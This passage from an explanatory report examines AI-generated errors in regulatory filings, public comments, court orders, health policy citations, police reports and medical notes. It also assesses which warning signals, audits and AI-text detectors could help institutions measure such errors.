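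Supporters reply that people stay in charge. Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which works with the AI company Atomic Canyon, told Axios that humans perform the final validation (*AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025). He thinks AI is useful for finding gaps in a safety analysis. That use is less worrying than drafting, because if the AI misses a gap, the engineers are no worse off than they were without it.

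In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf oppose using language models to generate licensing documents. One reason to share their concern is that engineers find faults in a design while writing its safety analysis. Someone who has to explain what happens when a pump fails may discover that nobody had thought about it. A person reviewing a model's fluent explanation is less likely to make that discovery, especially if the last twenty explanations were fine.

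There doesn't seem to be a public case of an invented reference in a nuclear licence application. The known AI drafts come mostly from trials, and their reviewers knew they were reading AI text.

### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Contractors often write much of the study, sometimes at the developer's expense. The agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences (Saren, *Using AI in NEPA Review*, 2025). Judges check whether the agency did this properly but don't redo the ecological analysis. In 2025 the Supreme Court told them to defer to agencies even more.

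Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has built a collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents and a benchmark, DraftNEPABench, for AI agents that write subsections of these documents. The agents cite their sources so that experts can look them up. A presentation at NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, lists drafting full NEPA sections among the uses to avoid, because AI generalizes patterns from one place to another, whereas the law requires an analysis of the particular site. For example, a model might cite real references to describe the frogs that usually live in that type of wetland, and only someone who had been there would know that this wetland didn't have them.

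Agencies are moving ahead with AI anyway. The Interior Department has ordered wider use of AI with a "human in the loop", according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, which warns developers that opponents may attack a permit because AI was used. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to study AI in its own permitting, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Evidence Plan Seeks to Review Use of AI in Permitting* (2026). In Australia, the mining industry has asked the government for $13 million to put AI into federal environmental approvals. The Biodiversity Council's *Robodebt for the environment* (2026) argues that the law is too vague to automate. Its title refers to an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from Australian welfare recipients.

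The best-documented invented references in this area came from Rainforest Reserves Australia, a conservation charity that campaigns against renewable energy, rather than from a developer. Its submissions to federal and state inquiries named a wind farm and government authorities that don't exist, and cited scientific articles that the supposed publisher said it had never published. Two American academics also objected to what the submissions claimed about their work. Pam (2025), in *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI*, reproduces the start of the Guardian Australia investigation that uncovered this. A journalist, a publisher and the misquoted experts found the faults, much as outsiders had in the Deloitte affair.

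One of the inquiries was a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation, according to the ANU Institute for Climate, Energy and Disaster Solutions' *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*. RenewEconomy's *Sloppy, misleading and funded by whom* describes senators questioning the charity about its campaign against the Moonlight Range wind farm, a $1 billion project that the Queensland government had cancelled. The deputy premier told ABC News that the decision hadn't taken the charity's submissions into account, and that 88% of the 142 local submissions opposed the project. A minister has an obvious reason to say so, but the local opposition gave the government a motive that didn't depend on science invented by a chatbot.

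In Southern Fried Science's *Phantom science*, developers citing nonexistent studies in their own impact assessments is still a hypothetical. These assessments run to hundreds of pages, and the people with the most reason to check the references are often local volunteers.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

American agencies must let the public comment on most new rules and must respond to the significant points people raise, though the process isn't a vote. Anyone can comment, generally without proving who they are, because an identity check would discourage people with legitimate views.

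People were submitting fake public comments in bulk before chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, many under the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million more under invented names. The commission's chairman had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and the commission went through with it, so there's little reason to think the fakes decided the outcome.

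Much of that text was repetitive, which helped investigators. Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments about Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments there. When Weiss asked people to pick out the machine-written ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew his comments.

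The biggest recent dispute concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, as Canary Media reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

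When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed commenters, at least three said they hadn't written the comments or knew nothing about them, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). So some of the comments were false, but estimating the total depends on how many people replied. Three denials among ten replies would suggest about 6,000 false comments, while three among a hundred would suggest about 600. The others may have come from real residents who clicked a button and let software choose the words. That would be lazy but not fraudulent, and an AI-text detector couldn't distinguish those comments from the false ones.

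State lawmakers also asked for an investigation, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). "Astroturf" means fake grassroots support. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* says only that an AI platform may have helped generate the emails.

People who get caught may face only light penalties. Aldo d'Aponte, the head of a London property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the nightclub Heaven in the names of neighbours who didn't exist. The court gave d'Aponte a conditional discharge and ordered payments of £85 and £26, according to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*.

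### How a flood misleads or buries

Fake comments can give officials a false idea of what the public wants. This shouldn't matter to an agency that weighs only arguments, but most members of the Southern California board are elected local politicians, who have good reason to care about 20,000 angry emails. Two members would have had to vote differently for the rules to pass. Nobody has shown that any member's vote depended on the emails.

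A flood of comments can also hide the useful ones. Suppose 20,000 comments arrive, of which 19,500 are copies of five form letters and 500 make separate points. Software can group the copies, leaving 505 texts, and the staff can read them all. Now suppose a chatbot has reworded each copy, so the software can't group them. If the staff have time to read 2,000 comments and can't tell which ones to pick, they will see about 50 of the 500 useful ones, and will probably miss a comment from an engineer who has noticed a real flaw in the rule.

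In 2025, nearly 626,000 people commented on a proposal to end protection of roadless national forests, and over 99% wanted to keep it, according to Eos, an earth science magazine. Nobody has suggested that these comments were fake, but reading them at two minutes each would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work.

Language models can group comments by argument instead of by wording, which would undo much of the damage in the invented example. A workshop organised by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory included a session on agencies that already use AI to evaluate comments. However, the software may file an unusual objection under a common one, so that the official who reads the summary doesn't learn of it.

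### Why harm could be large and late

An error in a court brief affects the parties to one case, but a regulator's decision can affect everyone who takes a drug or breathes a region's air. According to an opinion piece on ArcaMax, the Southern California rules would have prevented 2,500 premature deaths and 10,000 new cases of asthma. If that estimate is right, and the comments raised the chance of rejection by only five percentage points, the expected result is 125 more premature deaths. Both numbers are doubtful, because the estimate comes from supporters of the rules and the five points are invented. The board could also pass similar rules later, in which case the harm would come only from the delay.

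Some errors would take decades to show. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a serious reactor accident at 1 in 10,000 a year but misses a fault that makes the true chance ten times higher. The plant would still have a 96% chance of running for 40 years without such an accident, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the analysis was right.

There seems to be no public case in which an AI-written error in a regulatory filing injured a patient, caused an accident or demonstrably changed a rule. But regulators keep many of the files confidential and AI drafts are recent, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that these errors are harmless. Nor is it safe to assume that bad filings usually hurt people. In 2015 the EMA recommended suspending about 700 generic medicines, counting each form and strength separately, after French inspectors found that GVK Biosciences,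 an Indian company, had manipulated heart tracings in its trials for at least five years. The EMA reported no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. They were copies of established drugs, and a copy can be safe and effective even if its trial data are unreliable.

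## What happens when the trusted institution makes the AI error itself?

In most of the cases so far, an outsider submitted false text and the institution believed it. But judges' clerks, health officials, police officers and doctors use language models too, and people read their documents less suspiciously than a lawyer's brief. Under the "presumption of regularity", American courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone produces clear evidence otherwise. Most other readers assume the same thing, so a teacher who hears that a judge has blocked a law doesn't look up the cases cited in the order.

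Official documents often have no opponent to check them either. The side that wins a ruling has little reason to challenge its footnotes, and no opposing party is present when an officer writes up an arrest. The author also usually controls the correction. A lawyer caught citing a fake case has to explain it to a judge, but judges and government departments can decide how to describe their own mistakes, how much to explain, and whether the original versions stay available.

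### A judge's order in Mississippi

All of this happened in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or keeping diversity offices. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge for almost 40 years, temporarily blocked the law.

Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, according to Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. It listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them, and it attributed to the law four phrases that it doesn't contain, including "critical race theory". It also cited sworn statements from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

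The state, which had lost, pointed out the errors two days later. On 23 July the court took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected one dated 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original so that the appeals court would have a full record. Wingate refused, blamed clerical errors and wrote, "No further explanation is warranted," according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

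Wingate did explain in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him about the errors (Grassley (2025)). Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said the court had then mistakenly posted an early draft before the usual review, which includes citation-checking software. He had removed the order, he said, so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it in future cases.

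That is a good reason to mark an order as withdrawn, but a poor reason to hide it. Westlaw and Lexis had the same worry about the fake opinion in *Mata* and responded by adding a warning.

The explanation also doesn't account for the corrected order, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals decision that doesn't exist. Either the usual review missed an invented case, or Wingate's chambers skipped the review twice in four days, the second time after the state had warned them. Reporters at Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that July (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*), but Wingate didn't mention it in his letter three months later.

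In the Fifth Circuit's ruling of 22 October 2026, Judge Jerry Smith called Wingate's handling of the case "a botch job, to say the least." The court ordered the case moved to a new judge, a power it calls extraordinary, but imposed no sanction. Smith added that the appeals judges were "lucky" to have the original order. They could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

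It is hard to say how much harm the false text did. The ruling threw out a longer-lasting injunction that Wingate issued in August 2025, but the invented parties were in the earlier temporary order, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The appeals court also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so it might have thrown out the injunction anyway. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Nobody outside Wingate's chambers can really know whether they did. The teachers, who had written none of the false text, lost an injunction that had protected them for 14 months.

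### Other judges

Wingate isn't the only judge to have done this. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 and wrote to the courts' administrators about it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). An intern had used ChatGPT, and the opinion contained invented quotations. The defendant's lawyers reported them, but lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had already cited the opinion to their own judge as authority.

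An invented case can also get into an order through one of the parties, because busy judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court found that a trial judge's order in a divorce case relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently written the order. The fictitious cases came to light because the wife appealed.

Courts are now testing AI clerks more formally. The Los Angeles County Superior Court has a contract worth about $314,000 to try a Learned Hand tool that does research and helps draft tentative rulings, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy but hadn't published results by May 2026. The contract allows the court to use the tool on petitions from prisoners who say racial bias affected their convictions, though the court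 says it has no plans to do so.

Prisoners' petitions would be a bad place for courts to start using AI to draft decisions. Prisoners send them straight to the court, which appoints a lawyer only if it finds some merit in them. An invented fact in a draft refusal would therefore reach the judge before the prisoner had a lawyer to dispute it.

### Evidence for a policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions of its teen pregnancy prevention grants to require grantees to teach "body literacy", which the department describes as giving young people a clear understanding of how healthy bodies work. Its notices supported the idea with seven citations.

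Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and charities that sued, checked all seven citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Two of the articles didn't exist. Three had real authors but had never appeared in the journals named, and the similar articles Talmor found elsewhere didn't support the department's claims. One of those was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Talmor didn't challenge the other two citations.

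The department needed those studies because Congress reserves three-quarters of the money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. HHS admitted a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide, and the U.S. District Court (2026) in Washington reasoned that nobody can replicate a programme that has never run. Someone who asks a chatbot for research on a subject with hardly any is quite likely to get invented studies, though it isn't certain that this happened here. The judge called the false references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", inferring this from how they looked.

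In August, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from applying the policy while the case continues. The false citations were one of his reasons, but probably not the main one. The notices also banned "normalizing" sexual activity among minors without defining the term, and he doubted that anyone could prevent teen pregnancy without discussing sex. He didn't restore the grants HHS had already ended, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to.

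HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) notes that federal health policy had rested on suspected AI citations before. The best-known example is the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, which a commission chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published in May 2025. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that seven of the report's more than 500 sources didn't seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told NOTUS she hadn't written the paper on adolescent anxiety credited to her. The Washington Post then found a tag from OpenAI's software in the web addresses of some references, which is much stronger evidence of AI use than the style of a citation.

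The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a new version, in which reporters found more mistakes. Wingate called his errors "clerical", and the Australian official who checked Deloitte's footnotes also described the broken links as a formatting problem. These descriptions suggest that the argument is sound and only the paperwork is wrong. An outsider can test this by checking whether the author keeps, changes or drops the claim once its source turns out to be false.

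Deloitte did poorly on that test. Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who first raised the alarm, noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He took this to mean that the original claims had never been based on any particular source. The claims may have been common knowledge in the field, but then the footnotes did not show where they came from. The Australian government had published the report as its own evidence about a welfare system, and Deloitte's partial refund did not cover the time outsiders spent checking the report.

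### Police files

A policy report at least invites argument. People are more likely to treat a police file as a plain record of what happened.

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police file mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter, saying the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired within days, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

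The invented match probably wasn't decisive. The police inspectorate found that the force had exaggerated the threat in other ways and had looked for evidence to support a view it already held. People who do that are unlikely to question chatbot output that supports their view.

Some American police forces use AI to draft ordinary reports. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes a draft from the audio of an officer's camera, which the officer then edits and signs. In 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to send them AI-written reports, after seeing an otherwise excellent one that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. In Heber City, Utah, AI software that the police were testing wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The mention of the absent officer is the more worrying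 mistake because it reads like the rest of the report, whereas any officer would notice and delete the claim about the frog.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One doesn't keep the original AI draft, so a defence lawyer who finds a false sentence can't tell whether the officer or the software wrote it. California now requires its police to keep the first draft. About 95% of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no one cross-examines the officer about the report. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for reports drafted this way.

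### Doctors' notes

Researchers have measured error rates for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for Tortus, a company that sells such a tool, had doctors check 450 AI notes against transcripts of the consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something invented. The doctors rated 84 of these inventions, about one for every five notes, as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 3.45% of what was in the transcripts.

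Doctors are supposed to correct an AI scribe's note before signing it. If they catch 80% of the major fabrications (a figure assumed for illustration), a group of clinics that writes 100,000 notes a year would still file about 3,700 of them. Later doctors will often copy the text. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that half of the text in one American health system's records duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. Some scribes also delete the recording, so no one can check the note against it.

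But doctors who write their own notes make many mistakes too. Saul Weiner and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden recorders to see 36 physicians, then compared the notes from 105 visits with the recordings. Ninety per cent of the notes contained at least one error. The doctors left out 455 findings and recorded 181 that never occurred. That averaged 1.7 invented findings per note, compared with 0.4 inventions per note in Asgari's test of AI notes.

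The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Weiner's team worked from a list of expected findings, Asgari's counted sentences, and doctors hadn't yet edited the AI notes. Still, AI scribes quite possibly make medical records more accurate, in which case the before-and-after calculation of damage suggested earlier would give a negative number.

Human records of interviews have similar gaps. Michael Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared investigators' supposedly verbatim notes of interviews in child abuse cases with recordings, and found that the notes omitted a quarter of the relevant details the children had given. An AI transcript would probably have kept most of them. AI compares less well with people in court orders and policy reports, since a tired clerk may misquote a statute but would hardly ever invent four witnesses.

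### Who noticed

| Document | Who noticed the error | Why they were looking |
|---|---|---|
| Wingate's first order | Lawyers for the state | They had lost |
| Wingate's corrected order | Reporters at Mississippi Today | The first order had been full of errors |
| HHS grant notices | A lawyer for the grantees | Her clients' funding was at stake |
| *Make America Healthy Again* report | Reporters at NOTUS | The commission was politically controversial |
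| Deloitte report | A welfare academic | He knew the literature |
| West Midlands Police file | MPs and journalists | The ban had caused a national row |

The institution was not the first to find the error in any of these cases, and every document had outside readers with a reason to look. Like the databases of court cases, the list can't show how common AI errors are in internal briefings, minutes or case files, which have few such readers.

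The fake case in Wingate's corrected order shows how much the motive to look for errors matters. The state's lawyers read the first order closely enough to list its false parties and quotations. Reporters then publicly questioned the citation to the fake case, but it stayed in the replacement order. The plaintiffs didn't oppose the state's request for a correction, but they had just won, so they had little reason to look for errors themselves.

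Patients sometimes check their own records. Sigall Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems who had read their doctors' notes, and 21% of them reported a mistake. More than four in ten of those who reported one considered it serious. Checking helps only if patients read the notes, recognise the error and can get someone to fix it.

Patients are also less likely to object to an error that costs them nothing. In 21 of Weiner's 105 visits, the note justified a higher bill than the recorded consultation did, and in four it justified a lower one. The clinic gains when the note justifies too high a bill, and an insurer usually pays the extra without having heard the consultation.

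## Which warning signs matter, and who can see them?

An institution can't count on outsiders to find errors, so it needs signs it can monitor itself. A deployment signal is a sign that AI output is entering a trust-based setting, or that the setting's checks are failing. Many signals show only that people are using AI, which may do no harm.

The table ranks ten signals by how early they appear and how reliably they point to harm. The order is a judgment that nobody has tested.

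| Rank | Signal | Who can see it | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors found in random audits | The institution | Weeks after submissions arrive | How many submissions contain errors that auditors can recognise |
| 2 | Unverifiable references per hundred checked | The institution, or anyone if the documents are public | On arrival | Careless or dishonest sourcing |
| 3 | References that a model wrote without searching | AI developers | Before submission | A likely source of fabricated citations |
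| 4 | Bulk near-identical drafts | AI developers | Before submission | An organised campaign |
| 5 | Near-duplicate submissions | The institution | On arrival | The same, if nobody reworded the text |
| 6 | A jump in volume | The institution | On arrival | Strain on the people who check |
| 7 | Share of submissions that a detector flags | The institution, researchers | On arrival | AI use |
| 8 | Requests for court, journal or agency documents | AI developers | Before submission | Which settings will receive AI text |
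| 9 | More first-time submitters | The institution | On arrival | Who is arriving |
| 10 | Published incidents | Everyone | Months or years later | That the setting can fail |

Published incidents, such as the court decisions in Charlotin's database, come last because they arrive late and depend on someone noticing.

### What an institution can count

Most institutions already know how many submissions they receive. In the US federal courts, for example, self-represented plaintiffs filed 54.7% more cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it, according to *The New Pro Se*. A jump like this can have many causes, as the Marie Curie fellowships showed, but it strains staff whatever the cause. If submissions rise by 54.7% and staff can check no more than before, the chance that they check any given one falls by about 35%.

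First-time submission is a much weaker signal. *The New Pro Se* found that 79.4% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting came from plaintiffs whose names hadn't appeared in its sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Learning that a plaintiff is new raises the odds that the complaint is AI-drafted by only about 13%. Newcomers are also the people that access to justice is supposed to help, so a court would do better to track their share of complaints over time than to suspect each one.

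Near-duplicate texts are good evidence of fabrication. They helped to expose the fake net neutrality comments and the copied laboratory results submitted to the FDA. But a language model can reword every copy, so finding no duplicates proves very little. Some duplicates are also innocent. For example, a debt collector can lawfully file thousands of almost identical complaints.

Unverifiable references are more useful warning signs, because a clerk can spot them without understanding the subject. Staff would again need older submissions as a baseline, because the software tested in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found several citation errors in briefs that state supreme courts received before language models existed.

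If 0.4% of references are fake, a batch of 100 is too small to be a useful check, because it will contain no fakes about two times in three. A batch of 1,000 will contain about four. At three minutes each, 1,000 lookups take 50 hours, which most institutions could manage once a year. Fake references will become a weaker warning sign as more people check their references with software before they submit, because that removes the fakes and leaves every other error in place.

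### Random audits

In a random audit, staff pick submissions by lot and check each one thoroughly. The random choice matters because people otherwise check whatever looks suspicious, and AI is good at making documents look fine. If an office checks 500 suspicious submissions and finds 50 faulty, it still doesn't know how many of the thousands that looked fine are faulty too.

Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays most claims without seeing the patient's records, but each year it asks for the records behind a random sample of tens of thousands of claims. For 2024 it estimated that 7.66% of its spending on traditional Medicare, about $31.7 billion, was improper. Much of that was for care with missing or inadequate paperwork. Some of that care was presumably genuine, so the result of an audit like this depends a lot on what the auditors count as an error.

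Small audits give only a rough estimate of the share of submissions that are faulty. If auditors check 400 submissions and find 8 faulty, the best estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.9% to 3.9%. Estimating a 2% share to within half a percentage point requires checking about 3,000 submissions. Checking 400 a year would probably reveal a rise from 2% to 6%, but not one from 2% to 3%.

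Random audits are nearly the only way to estimate the true error rate, but there are others. An office could plant errors to measure what share its staff catch, then divide the number of real errors they catch by that share. If they notice 30 faulty submissions a year and catch 20% of planted ones, about 150 faulty submissions probably arrived. This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and a court could hardly plant a fake case in a real lawsuit. Software can also check every submission for one kind of error, such as references to papers that don't exist, but this doesn't measure how common other kinds are.

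A more serious weakness of audits is that auditors can't count what they can't recognise. The US tax authority audits random taxpayers to estimate how much tax people evade. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton et al., 2021) found that these audits miss most of the evasion that goes through offshore accounts and certain private businesses. A random audit of patent applications would likewise miss a plausible experiment that nobody ran, unless the auditors could demand the laboratory records.

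An institution can partly correct for this by planting errors in the audit sample too. If auditors find 80% of the planted errors, the 2% above becomes 2.5%. A random audit therefore gives a minimum estimate of the error rate, which staff can then improve. None of the other nine signals gives even a minimum for errors in general.

### What a detector's flag means

AI-text detectors can estimate how much AI writing a group of submissions contains, but they are much less reliable for judging any one person's work. They appeal to busy institutions because they are quick.

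Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and an institution runs it on 10,000 submissions.

| | 2% are AI-written | 35% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written submissions | 200 | 3,500 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 2,800 |
| False flags | 98 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are false | 38% | 2% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when AI use is rare, more than a third of the people it flags did not use AI. Almost every flag is correct when AI use is common, though 65 people still face a false accusation.

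The false flags do much less harm to an estimate for the whole group. If *f* is the share flagged, *t* the share of AI text that the detector catches and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

share that is AI-written = (*f* − *a*) / (*t* − *a*)

In the first column this gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or exactly 2%, the correct figure. The institution can estimate how much AI text it receives, even though it can't reliably tell who sent it.

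Even a correct flag shows only that someone used AI, not that the submission contains an error. Suppose that in the second column 5% of AI-written submissions and 2% of human ones contain a material error. About 141 of the 2,865 flagged submissions would be faulty, so about 95% would be sound. Another 164 or so faulty submissions, more than half the total, would be unflagged. Checking flagged submissions first would beat checking at random in this example, but an office that checked only those would miss most of the faulty ones.

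### False alarms and non-native writers

The 1% false-alarm rate is too high for the best detectors and far too low for the worst. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested the latest version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and Pangram flagged two. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The popular Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25%. In the first column of the example, that rate would produce about 2,470 false flags alongside the 160 correct ones.

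*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors, a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. The detectors they tested wrongly classed more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Detectors tend to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable. The false alarms fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the non-native essays, so an honest writer could escape suspicion by using AI.

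Newer evidence is more reassuring about commercial detectors. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and its false-alarm rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade it. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they got similar results with Pangram, another detector.

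Text length may explain some of the disagreement. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that after the 2023 study, the detection company Turnitin reported a significantly higher false-alarm rate for non-native writers only on texts below its tool's recommended minimum of 300 words. This is Turnitin's account of its own product. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors and people mistake autistic writers' style for AI, but nobody seems to have measured this well.

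Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after a native speaker edited them, using texts from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Editing cut one detector's false alarm rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. Editing can therefore help or hurt an honest writer, depending on which detector the institution uses.

Human suspicion is no better. Admissions staff in the study by Isley and colleagues could tell AI essays from human ones better than chance, but about a third of the essays they thought were AI-written weren't classed that way by GPTZero.

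Even an accurate detector gives an accused person little evidence to respond to, because it produces only a verdict and a score. Plagiarism software shows the copied passage, so anyone can compare the two texts. Nobody should lose a case, a grant or a job over a detector's result alone. A false reference is much fairer evidence because a clerk can look it up.

### Measuring AI use in California's courts

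*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026 by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study of complaints from four state courts. Because detectors handle debt-collection complaints badly, the researchers excluded those cases from their main figures for Santa Clara and San Francisco counties.

Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and repeats a lot of wording, which gives AI detectors fewer clues. Researchers ran one detector on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara and got results from 10% to 98% AI-written, depending on the settings. This supports Georgetown Law's objection to using detectors on court papers without first testing them on legal text.

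The researchers needed legal documents of known origin to choose sensible settings. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), mostly a local summary of the study, they used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, along with a set of comparison documents. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like the filings with fake citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

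In a simplified version of such an estimate, a detector gives old filings an average score of 0.2 and hallucinated ones 0.7. If new complaints average 0.4, about 40% of them are probably AI-assisted, because 0.4 is 40% of the way from 0.2 to 0.7. The method doesn't require the detector to be right about any single complaint.

The share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Focal News reports that the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among complaints by people without lawyers, and was about a third among complaints by lawyers. Lawyers probably wrote most of the AI-assisted complaints, since the overall share is only a little higher than the share for lawyers.

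The figure is much higher than the 18% of federal complaints that Shah and Levy's detector flagged in early 2026. The courts and the mix of cases differ, but an untuned detector may also have missed many complaints, since Stanford HAI found that existing tools either failed on legal text or needed extensive tuning.

The Stanford estimates have weaknesses too. The method relies on filings with fake cases. These come from the least careful users, who probably changed little of what the chatbot wrote. Complaints by people who edited the chatbot's text look less like these filings, so the method may undercount AI use, and the researchers call their estimates conservative. But some entries in Charlotin's database, which supplied the filings, involve unconfirmed AI use. Fake cases also turn up mostly in briefs, which argue about the law, while complaints mainly set out facts. If the detector reacts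 to that difference, the estimates could be too high or too low.

Leaving out debt cases makes sense statistically because collection companies file from templates. But many of these cases end in default judgments, so the study can't show how much AI text reaches the part of the court that checks filings least.

The study also didn't measure errors. Pfefferkorn, who took no part in it, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Dan Ho, one of the study's authors, said AI could improve complaints by people who have little access to legal knowledge, but he also worried about it making unreliable arguments even when the citations are real. A random audit of the same complaints would show which outcome is more common.

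KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that researchers expect AI-written text to become harder to detect as developers train models to imitate human style. Filings that cite invented cases may also become rarer if newer models make up fewer of them, and researchers would then lose their best examples of text that is certainly AI-written.

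### What AI developers can see

AI developers could measure how people use their models before any document reaches an institution. A company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask for, whether the model searched the web, and whether many accounts are requesting the same text.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere used a language model to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations, without any person reading them. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Counting only requests to "write a brief" would therefore miss many AI-assisted briefs.

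The study's categories don't separate court papers or grant applications from other writing, though OpenAI could presumably add categories for them. The study also covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out law firms and universities with business subscriptions.

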